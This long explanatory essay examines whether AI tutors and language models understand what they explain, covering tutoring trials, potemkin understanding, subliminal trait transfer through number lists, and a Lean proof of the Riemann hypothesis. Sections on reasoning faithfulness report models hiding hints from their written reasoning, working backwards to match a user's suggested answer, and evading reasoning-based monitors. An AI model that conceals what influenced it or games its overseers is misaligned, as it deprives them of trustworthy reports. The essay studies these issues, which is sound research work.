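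Copying the openings the programs play most often could explain some of this, and a Go program also evaluated the play. But professionals can't copy for long, because a game soon reaches a position that nobody has studied. They probably learned something general by comparing their moves with a program's and working out why its moves were better. If so, the programs were more like a very good answer key than a teacher, because the professionals worked out the explanations themselves.

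Teaching a person everything a program knows is much harder. In *Challenge*, Daniel Filan (2021) invited people to learn all that the best Go program knows, well enough to write a new program that played just like it without copying its numbers. One commenter asked whether this knowledge would fit into a year's course for professionals. Another, Richard Ngo, doubted that the goal was manageable and compared it to turning an athlete's ingrained instincts into a set of statements. Filan said he would be surprised if it took less than ten person-years.

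### Language models teaching language models

Language models can at least explain a lesson in words. *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) tested whether one model could teach another to answer questions that required reasoning, using models far weaker than today's. The teacher could explain only a fixed share of the questions, so it had to choose which ones. It used a few samples of the pupil's work to predict how the pupil would answer each question with and without help, then explained the questions where it predicted help would make the most difference. When it chose this way, even a weaker model could teach a stronger one.

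The researchers also gave the teacher examples of human explanations that had corrected the pupil's mistakes. The teacher then wrote explanations that helped this pupil more than its ordinary ones did. The researchers next put some explained questions into the pupil's prompt and had it answer new questions on its own. The pupil did better on those too, but human explanations helped more than a model's in the experiments that compared the two.

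Saha and colleagues also asked the teacher to mislead the pupil, whose score fell to the level of random guessing. The pupil used whatever explanation it received, so its score depended heavily on whether the explanation pointed to the right answer, and much less on whether it would have satisfied someone who could object or ask a question.

### With the tutor's help and without it

Human pupils are harder to study, partly because their answers during a lesson may not show what they have learned. A pupil who solves a problem after three hints may only have followed the hints, so evidence of learning has to come from work the pupil later does without help.

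*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial on Eedi, an online maths platform, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Pupils who got the first question of a unit wrong received either a written hint or a typed conversation with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a language model that Google had trained for teaching. A person checked every message LearnLM wrote. The pupils then tried the same question again, and later answered the first question of the next unit, which was on a new topic.

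| Help received | Same question again | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Students did better with a human tutor than with a written hint, by about 26 percentage points on the repeated question but only 4.5 points on the next topic. Most of the apparent benefit of a conversation was therefore help with a single question.

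LearnLM's pupils did best on the new topic, but their lead over the human tutors' pupils was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. LearnLM also had help from the platform, which gave it the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, so it didn't have to diagnose the mistake. The supervisors sent about three quarters of its messages unchanged or nearly so. They most often stepped in to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had lost patience. They found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages.

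AI tutors working without human supervision have since matched human tutors in a larger trial. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested 2,383 people on questions like those in the GRE, an exam for admission to American graduate schools. Each person took a 27-question test, spent an hour with a human tutor, an AI tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a new test unaided. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points compared with the videos, or between one and a half and two more correct answers. Human tutors' average advantage over AI tutors was 0.58 points, small enough to meet the researchers' standard for equivalence. For the verbal section alone, the results did not establish equivalence.

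Northcutt and colleagues also asked 51 expert tutors to compare the models' lesson plans and practice problems, and scored the conversations for good teaching habits such as asking the student to explain. Some models that did badly on these measures still produced gains as large as the human tutors'. The researchers suspect that speed partly explains this. In the maths sessions, students with faster tutors sent more messages, students who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those students improved more. Students who did more practice may have taught themselves a good deal, but the trial can't show how much because no group spent the hour on practice problems alone.

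Other trials suggest that practice often matters more than the tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year study of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches pupils instead of giving them answers, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as when pupils use the same practice site without AI. The median pupil messaged the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Even a tutor with perfect understanding would have done little better with pupils who didn't talk to it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment in which pupils practised each kind of problem until they could solve it reliably. Adding AI help led to only marginally significant gains on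 a later test, mostly on material the pupils had already practised.

University students have had better results. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports that an AI tutor improved learning among 334 students preparing for an exam that rewarded good marks. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use any AI tool they liked. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, these students averaged 7.2 points more than the others, who scored 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

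Contractor and Reyes then read the chat logs. Students who mainly asked ChatGPT to explain things kept their advantage a week later. Students who had it write the essay handed in better essays on the day, but lost the advantage when they had to write alone. The students chose how to use ChatGPT, so other differences between them may have contributed. Still, what they learned from the same tool seems to have depended on what they asked it to do.

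### Better homework and worse exams

The gap between students' work with AI and their work alone can become very large in ordinary schooling. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in one county in central China for up to 30 months. The data included homework scores, the time each assignment took, and marks in monthly exams taken without books or AI.

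In June 2025 the students reported when they had first used generative AI. The researchers compared the change in users' scores after they started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never used it. Within about six months, users' homework scores were 18% higher than the average before AI, and an assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64, but their monthly exam scores were 20% lower. Scores in the high school and university entrance exams, which cover years of material, fell more slowly, by 24% and 18% respectively among students who had used AI for two years or more.

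The losses were concentrated among the 81% of users who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that AI was doing the work. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got about the same exam results.

This was not a randomised trial, and the starting dates came from the students' own memories or account records. Some students might have taken up AI and stopped studying because they were losing interest in school. But users and non-users had almost identical scores before the users started, and only five students without AI had a fall this large in six months. Strömberg and colleagues also cite a randomised trial with about 1,000 Turkish high school students, in which an AI tool that would give direct answers improved practice scores but lowered scores in a closed-book maths exam by 17%.

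Results from ALEKS, an online maths course, show a similar split. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems answered by drawing on an interactive graph. On supervised questions about earlier material, the odds of a correct answer fell by a cumulative 25%. A student who used to get 80% right would now get 75%. On unsupervised assessments, the same method showed a large rise.

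These falls in exam results don't show that the AI models failed to understand the homework, since the high homework marks suggest that their answers were usually right. A student who copies a correct solution learns little, even if the best mathematician in the school wrote it. If exam results measured the model's understanding, the same model would understand algebra when one student asked it for explanations but not when another asked it for answers.

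### Lessons that nobody understood

Textbooks teach without understanding anything. They seem to do this by carrying the lessons of authors who understood the subject. A language model has been trained on thousands of textbooks, so if its lesson works, the understanding behind it may also belong to the people who wrote those books.

A model can pass on a preference without giving a lesson about it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an example in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a language model that it loved owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't simply a number list, then trained another copy of the original model on the rest. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before the training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

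The lists contained no coded message that a reader could learn from. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and pupil came from different underlying models. Two copies of one network start with the same weights, so training the pupil to imitate the teacher's output on almost anything tends to move its weights closer to the teacher's, which also passes on the teacher's other behaviour. Abilities can be passed on this way too. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then had a copy of the original, untrained network imitate it on images of random noise, using only outputs unrelated to digits. The copy then recognised more than half of real digits, compared with the tenth expected from guessing.

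The digit network passes a literal reading of the teaching test, because its pupil could do something new without help. But it taught nothing about digits that anyone could state, so a tester should choose pupils who don't share the teacher's network. AlphaZero's first pupils were earlier versions of itself, so their progress was weak evidence that people could learn the same concepts, and the four grandmasters were a much better check.

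### A stricter test

A textbook can't respond to its reader's mistakes, so a stricter teaching test would assess how the teacher responds to a pupil's mistakes as well as the pupil's results.

Suppose a nine-year-old works out 63 − 28 and gets 45 instead of 35. At least two mistakes lead to this answer. The child may have taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so that 8 − 3 gives 5 and 6 − 2 gives 4. Or the child may have borrowed ten to make 13 − 8 = 5, but forgotten to reduce the 6 to a 5. A tutor who sees only the 45 can't tell which. A second problem may not settle it, but 84 − 37 will, because a child who takes the smaller digit from the larger will answer 53, and one who forgets to reduce the tens will answer 57. To choose that problem, the tutor has to work out what answer each mistake would produce.

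The tutor then has to adapt the explanation to the mistake. A child who swaps the digits needs to see that 4 − 7 is a different question from 7 − 4. A child who forgets to reduce the tens needs to see where the extra ten came from, perhaps by exchanging one bundle of ten sticks for single ones. An explanation that helps one child may be no use to the other. In the Eedi trial, LearnLM was given the diagnosis, and human supervisors did some of the adapting. In the GRE trial, the models had to plan lessons from each student's wrong answers, but the results don't show whether a correct diagnosis helped the student improve.

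The child might then ask a question that the lesson didn't prepare the tutor for, such as whether 84 − 37 can be worked out as 50 − 3, since 80 − 30 is 50 and 4 − 7 is minus 3. A tutor that knows only the standard method may say that this is wrong, while one that understands subtraction will see that it gives the correct answer, 47, and can explain why the two methods agree. Alison Hills's account of understanding requires much the same ability, since it emphasizes carrying a reason over to a similar case.

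Finally, the child should work alone, some days later, on a problem that looks different, such as finding how long it is from 2:40 to 5:10. A child who has only memorised "borrow ten" may subtract 240 from 510 and answer 2 hours and 70 minutes, while one who has understood borrowing will exchange an hour for 60 minutes and get 2 hours and 30 minutes.

A tester needs comparison groups to separate the tutor's contribution from the pupil's. One group could practise for the same length of time with an answer key. Another could read transcripts of lessons that the same tutor gave to other children. If the tutor's pupils did no better than the transcript readers, its responses to individual pupils would have added nothing measurable to what children could learn from a fixed text.

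This test would be much harder to pass without understanding, though a program could still do it with a prewritten list of common subtraction mistakes and a remedy for each. A better test would use a subject whose common mistakes nobody has catalogued. Failing would not always show that a system doesn't understand the subject, since many excellent mathematicians don't know what confuses a nine-year-old.

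## Does a correct explanation show that the explainer understands?

A Go program that can explain why a move is good may still be unable to explain how it chose that move. *Explaining the subject* means giving the reasons something is so, and *explaining oneself* means describing how one reached one's own answer. A tester needs an independent record of a system's internal processing to check its explanation of itself. Researchers have tested language models on both kinds of explanation and found different kinds of errors in each.

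### Keystone questions

An examiner testing whether a student understands haikus can't ask about every poem, so they ask for a definition and perhaps show the student a poem or two. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works with people and why it may not work with machines.

One argument is that a few questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. For example, a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. A student who thinks the middle line has eight will make the same mistake in every example, so one good question is enough to catch it.

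In their notation, X is the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as every poem that someone might take for a haiku. An *interpretation* is a function f that gives each string a 1 if it counts as a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have, including the mistaken ones. A *keystone* is a minimal set of strings S such that

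if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who misunderstands the concept gets at least one item in the keystone wrong. A *keystone question* is a single question that, among people, only those who understand the concept answer correctly.

Suppose people hold only three views about haikus: the correct one, the view that the middle line has eight syllables, and the view that any three lines will do. Suppose also a machine accepts 5-7-5 poems unless they are about trains.

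| Interpretation | 5-8-5 poem about rain | 5-7-5 poem about a frog | 5-7-5 poem about a train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f\*) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "The middle line has eight" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Any three lines will do" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The machine's | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rain poem is a keystone question for people, since only those with the correct view reject it. The machine also rejects it but gets the train poem wrong, and no examiner used to testing people would have thought to ask about trains. Mancoridis and colleagues call this pattern of answers *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. They call any string where f(x) ≠ f\*(x), such as the train poem, a potemkin.

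Let Fₗ be the set of interpretations that language models can have. If Fₗ is the same as Fₕ, an exam that works for people also works for models. The exam can also work when the sets differ, as long as a model with any misunderstanding in Fₗ would fall short of full marks, because it might happen to detect misunderstandings that no person has ever had. Mancoridis and colleagues sometimes write as if the sets had to be the same, which is slightly too strong. But teachers have long experience of how people misunderstand things and very little of how models do. Without more experience of models, the only good reason to trust an exam designed for people would be that models misunderstand things in the same ways as people.

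*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from validity theory, the study of when a test score justifies a claim about a hidden trait. It warns researchers not to simply apply tests designed for people to language models.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues then looked for potemkins, using definitions as the keystone and checking whether models that could define a concept could also use it. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked each model to define every concept and marked 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct.

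The models also did three tasks with each concept. First, they classified examples as true instances or not. For the biases, the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and psychologists had voted on whether each post showed a given bias. Second, the models generated their own instances under constraints, such as writing about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". Third, they edited examples to make them instances or stop them being instances, for example by completing a haiku with a missing part.

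The *potemkin rate* is the share of these answers that the model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. Guessing gets half of the classifying questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate on those questions so that a rate of 1 corresponds to guessing. The last two columns of the table show the rates without the doubling.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers | Range across models |
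|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 27.5% | 23.5% to 33% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% | 23% to 62% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 29% to 52% |

In one example, GPT-4o gave a clear and correct explanation of the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and it recognised this when asked about them. Mancoridis and colleagues think no person would give this combination of answers. Someone who couldn't find a rhyme might do much the same, though they would probably admit it at the time.

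Stating one definition may be too easy a test of understanding, since a student who can state the quadratic formula may still not know how to use it. The researchers therefore also required models to classify several examples correctly to pass. Models that met this stricter standard did only modestly better on ten further examples.

### Models that reject their own answers

Marking poems and payoff tables is slow, so Mancoridis and colleagues also devised an automatic procedure in which the model marks its own answers. It starts with a question from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects. If the model gets the question right, it writes five more questions on the same concept and answers them. It judges in a separate query whether each answer is correct. Some models approve everything, so the researchers also have the model write a subtly wrong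 version of each answer and judge that.

Claude, for instance, wrote a question about someone at a family reunion who says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." It answered that the two people were third cousins. This is right because they are great-grandchildren of brothers, but Claude disagreed with the answer when marking it.

A disagreement means that either the answer or the marking was wrong. The researchers call their figure a lower bound because the procedure misses a mistake whenever a model approves its own wrong answer. The average was 0.62 on the doubled scale, so disagreements occurred 31% of the time.

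The lower bound holds only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. A model that tries to make an answer wrong may change the wording but leave the answer correct, and it then loses a mark if it rightly accepts that answer. The instructions also require the model to accept an answer only if the reasoning is completely correct, so it may reject a good answer over a trivial fault.

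In a simpler check, each model gave five true and five false examples of every concept and later judged whether each one was an example. The models contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average, but GPT-4o did so 32% of the time. The rate was 2% for DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and 6.5% for the related model DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. Written reasoning seems to help a model judge its own examples consistently, but it didn't help with the self-marking, where R1 was wrong 25% of the time and V3 19%.

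### What the failure rates mean

Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people, so it is hard to tell how bad a 27.5% error rate is. Instead, they argue from selected mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. Benchmark papers often lack a human comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found 305 papers without a human score and 146 with one.

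The argument depends on the claim that people who can define a concept can use it. Teachers have good reason to doubt this. The Harvard physicist Eric Mazur found that his students could recite Newton's third law, which implies that two colliding bodies push on each other equally hard. Many of them still thought that a heavy truck pushes harder on a small car than the car pushes on the truck, so reciting the law didn't show that they could use it.

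Some of the tasks are also hard for reasons that have little to do with the concept. In game theory, an outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. One generating task asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, and could also require that no number appear twice. Even a student who understood the idea would need some trial and error. The average failure rate in generating across the seven models was about 71% for game theory and 16% for the biases. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects the game theory results.

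A model can also fail to use something its network has computed. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes counting tasks in which a model's final answer drifted away from the correct value as its written working grew longer. When the model made such errors, the researchers could usually still recover the correct value by probing the network's internal state. This looks more like a mistake by a tired expert than a misunderstanding.

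Even so, the pattern Mancoridis and colleagues describe appears elsewhere. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports that two models flawlessly explained how to compare decimals by lining up the decimal points, but could not reliably compare them. When a child thinks 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, the child's explanation is usually wrong too, such as that 11 is bigger than 9, and a teacher can use it to correct the mistake. A teacher could not tell from the models' explanations that they would make this kind of mistake.

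The seven models are also old. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, warns that many of them judge what AI can do from models well behind the best available. It adds that a lagging study isn't necessarily wrong. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the potemkin benchmark on 2026 models, though two smaller studies come close.

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), models had to work out the rules of a physical world and then rewrite them in a form they could apply. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials. In both failures, it stated a rule correctly and then dropped or distorted it in the rewrite. GPT-5.5 got the content right in all five trials but failed three because its rules were bloated or badly connected. Five trials are too few to estimate a rate, but GPT-5.5's results suggest that language models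 don't inevitably lose or distort correct rules when rewriting them.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small models on problems about competing for customers by choosing a location. GPT-4.1-mini stated the right principle in 18.5% to 33.3% of cases, depending on the instructions, but it both stated the principle and acted correctly in only one of 135 judgements. GPT-5-mini did better. Under one set of instructions, it stated the principle in 25.9% of cases and acted correctly in the same share, but in 14.8% of all cases it stated the principle and still acted wrongly.

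A correct definition from a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model can use the concept, and probably weaker than the same definition from a person. We won't know how much weaker until someone gives people the same tasks.

### How Claude adds

A model's account of itself can be wrong even when everything it says about the subject is right. The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which the Anthropic researchers Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a copy of the network out of features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge and mapped which features influenced which.

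They found two routes running in parallel. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other finds the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Neither route is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, but it is a wrong description of what the network did. Claude presumably took the explanation from its training text, in which people explain addition by carrying, and nothing in its training showed it how its own network adds.

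A tester who believed the account would draw the wrong conclusions. Carrying works for numbers of any length, but an estimate and a last digit settle the answer only if the estimate is within five of it, so they would not be enough for most long sums. Claude may have other methods for those, but its description of this sum doesn't show what they are.

The study also found a case in which Claude worked backwards from a suggested answer. The researchers asked for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and added that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that the answer was therefore 4. The tracing showed that it had got 0.8 by working out what number times five gives 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the answer is 3. The written steps misdescribed how the network got 0.8 and were also mathematically wrong, and anyone with a calculator could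 have caught the mathematical error without tracing the network.

These are single cases in one fairly small model, and the copy only approximates the original network. They show that an account can fail to match the process it describes, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Hints that go unmentioned

*Reasoning models* are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. This ought to be a better record of how they reached the answer than an explanation given afterwards, just as people describe their thinking more accurately while thinking aloud than from memory.

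In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what led to its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, or an answer hidden in the data attached to the question. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

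*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites this result, along with a similar one from 2023, as a reason to train models to put more of what influenced them into their reasoning. Researchers have also asked how general the problem is. An account that leaves out a hint is incomplete, but the rest of it may be accurate. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that reading a model's reasoning catches bad behaviour better than watching its actions alone, and that longer reasoning usually reveals more. A tester can therefore treat the reasoning as useful evidence when it mentions an influence, but can't conclude much when it doesn't.

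*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model's reasoning can be faithful. It can help a reader predict the model's answers to related questions, or it can reveal that something, such as a hint, influenced the answer. Training models to reason more briefly mostly reduced the first kind of faithfulness and largely spared the second. The first kind is closer to what a tester of understanding wants, because an explanation should apply to more than one question.

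*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and found that their written reasoning could be misleading even when they needed it to solve the problem. This counts against another hope, that a model rationalises only when it already has the answer, so what it writes must be the real work if the problem is too hard to solve without writing.

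The figures are not fixed, however. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes visible reasoning as something a network learns to produce because it helps with the output, not as a full account of the computation. Its procedure made models' reasoning more revealing, including where earlier training had made it less revealing. Better training could presumably have raised the 25% too.

### Solving hard problems without writing anything

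Reasoning models used to need to write out their reasoning to do anything difficult, but this is changing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests new models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that several properties that let people oversee these models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

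One of the tests used maths problems and allowed no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take about six minutes. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported in September that safety researchers thought Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text.

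The institute also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but were still less able to do so consistently over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without such an instruction.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text after initial training also reason better without writing out their steps. Some changes to the network's design also improve this ability. Later reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

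If Astra can solve a 40-minute problem without writing, it may have the answer before it writes the first line of its solution, and a tester can't tell from the page. This makes a model's account of how it solved a problem less trustworthy. But a correct solution still explains why the answer is right, even if the model wrote it after finding the answer. Published proofs in mathematics also rarely follow the order in which their authors had the ideas.

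### People invent reasons too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know why they did something and make up a plausible reason. They described a 1931 experiment that closely resembles the hint studies. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to attach a weight to one cord, set it swinging and catch it while holding the other. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

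Maier then asked how they had thought of it. Some said it had just dawned on them. One, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even when Maier pressed them.

That figure isn't directly comparable with Claude's 25% and R1's 39%, because the tests differ. A model has the hint in its input and can refer to it at any time, while Maier's participants may barely have noticed the cord. They also weren't thinking aloud. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more accurately while working than when they look back. A reasoning model writes as it works, so by that standard its reports should have been more accurate than those of Maier's participants.

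Nisbett and Wilson also asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. From left to right, the pairs got 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone, when asked, denied that it had affected their choice. Critics have objected that position may not have been the real reason. Shoppers may have worked along the table comparing quality and kept the latest pair when they saw no difference. They would then have ended up with the last pair without caring where it was, and their denials would have been partly right.

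Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in these situations report a common theory of why people do such things, without looking inward at all. A shopper mentions the knit of the stockings because people commonly believe that shoppers choose stockings for their knit or sheerness. As evidence, they pointed out that outsiders who only hear about the situation tend to guess the same reasons. Claude's talk of carrying fits this description closely, because it gave the reason anyone would have guessed.

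People overrate how well they can explain how things work. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, because trying to explain the devices had shown them how little they knew. They were much better at judging their knowledge of film plots and of procedures such as baking biscuits.

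Asking people to explain something is a far better test than asking whether they understand it. Their explanation fails where their knowledge runs out, and both they and the examiner can see it. A language model's explanation may not fail there. For example, GPT-4o could explain the ABAB rhyme scheme but had trouble using it to write a verse.

### Whether the explanation test survives

A false account of how someone reached a solution doesn't show that they fail to understand it. Most of Maier's participants gave a false account of how they thought of the pendulum, but any of them could presumably have said that the weight helped by keeping the cord swinging far enough to reach. That explanation is correct wherever they got the idea.

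So a test of whether a system understands a subject should not include the system's account of how it reached its answer. Schank's test required such an account, and many people would fail it.

Such accounts also matter because people often can't check the answer itself. Suppose a model recommends a drug because the notes mention that the consultant likes it, but explains the choice with three paragraphs about the patient's kidneys. The doctor will check the kidneys. Without an explanation, the doctor might at least have reread the notes.

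Asking a system to explain a subject is still a worthwhile test if the tester also checks that the system can use what it has explained. A system that defines a haiku should then have to sort unfamiliar poems, and one that explains carrying should have to do long sums. The tester should include cases that no human student would get wrong, such as the poem about a train, because models may make mistakes that people don't. The tester should also give the same poems and sums to people whose explanations were equally good. If they also get a quarter of the answers wrong, the model's errors are no special evidence that it only appears to understand.

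## The machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the demand for an explanation

GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme but had trouble writing in it. In contrast, by November 2026 a language model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open conjecture in mathematics, but nobody could explain why it was true.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which adds up one term for every whole number:

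ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ⋯

When s is 2, the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. Euler found that multiplying together one factor for each prime gives the same total, as Dunn (2026) shows in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, an interactive guide that Claude wrote on request. The product equals the sum because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, and this equality means the zeta function carries information about the primes. Bernhard Riemann studied the function for complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 he conjectured that, apart from some "trivial" zeros, it equals zero only where the real part of s is ½. If so, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

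### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, along with a generalized version that covers primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. His four-page note described the mathematics only in fragments. The proof was a program in Lean, a language for writing mathematical arguments so precisely that a computer can check every step. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments to guide a reader. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

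No readable paper came with the proof. Alpöge's note mentioned an English draft of more than 250,000 pages, which he thought too unreadable to post. Three days later he wrote on X that this figure had been a joke. The real length was 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Alpöge said he had assumed he couldn't produce anything readable, so he had worked from the Lean code and aimed for length. Forshaw's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026) still gave the larger figure on 4 December.

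### What a formal proof guarantees

To prove that two even numbers have an even sum, a person might only write 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Lean also needs a definition of "even" and a justification for factoring out the 2. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, we know the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of who or what found the proof and even if nobody has read it.

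Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof from an AI. Torres (2026) lists them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*:

1. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement, and not an altered one?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

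In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published on 21 November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that the proof had passed all four checks. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

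A human reader still has to answer the first of Buzzard's questions. Klowden and Tao (2026) illustrate this in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* with Fermat's last theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. Here, the natural numbers start at 1. If a programmer lets them start at 0, 0³ + 5³ = 5³ is a solution, and Lean will certify that the theorem is false.

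A Lean check also doesn't cover any English account that comes with the code. In a paper Torres discusses, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, did not correspond to the written version. So an AI's explanation of a verified proof may still be wrong, and someone has to check it separately.

Klowden and Tao are mainly concerned with what a good human proof offers besides its deductions, such as why the argument works, whether it would work elsewhere and how someone might reconstruct it. A reader also learns which steps are crucial and which are routine. An AI trained only to produce formally correct proofs could leave this out. They call such proofs "odorless", because experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by a kind of smell before they check the details.

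### What people have worked out so far

Readers quickly extracted an outline. Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated map with links to the Lean code, divides the argument into three parts.

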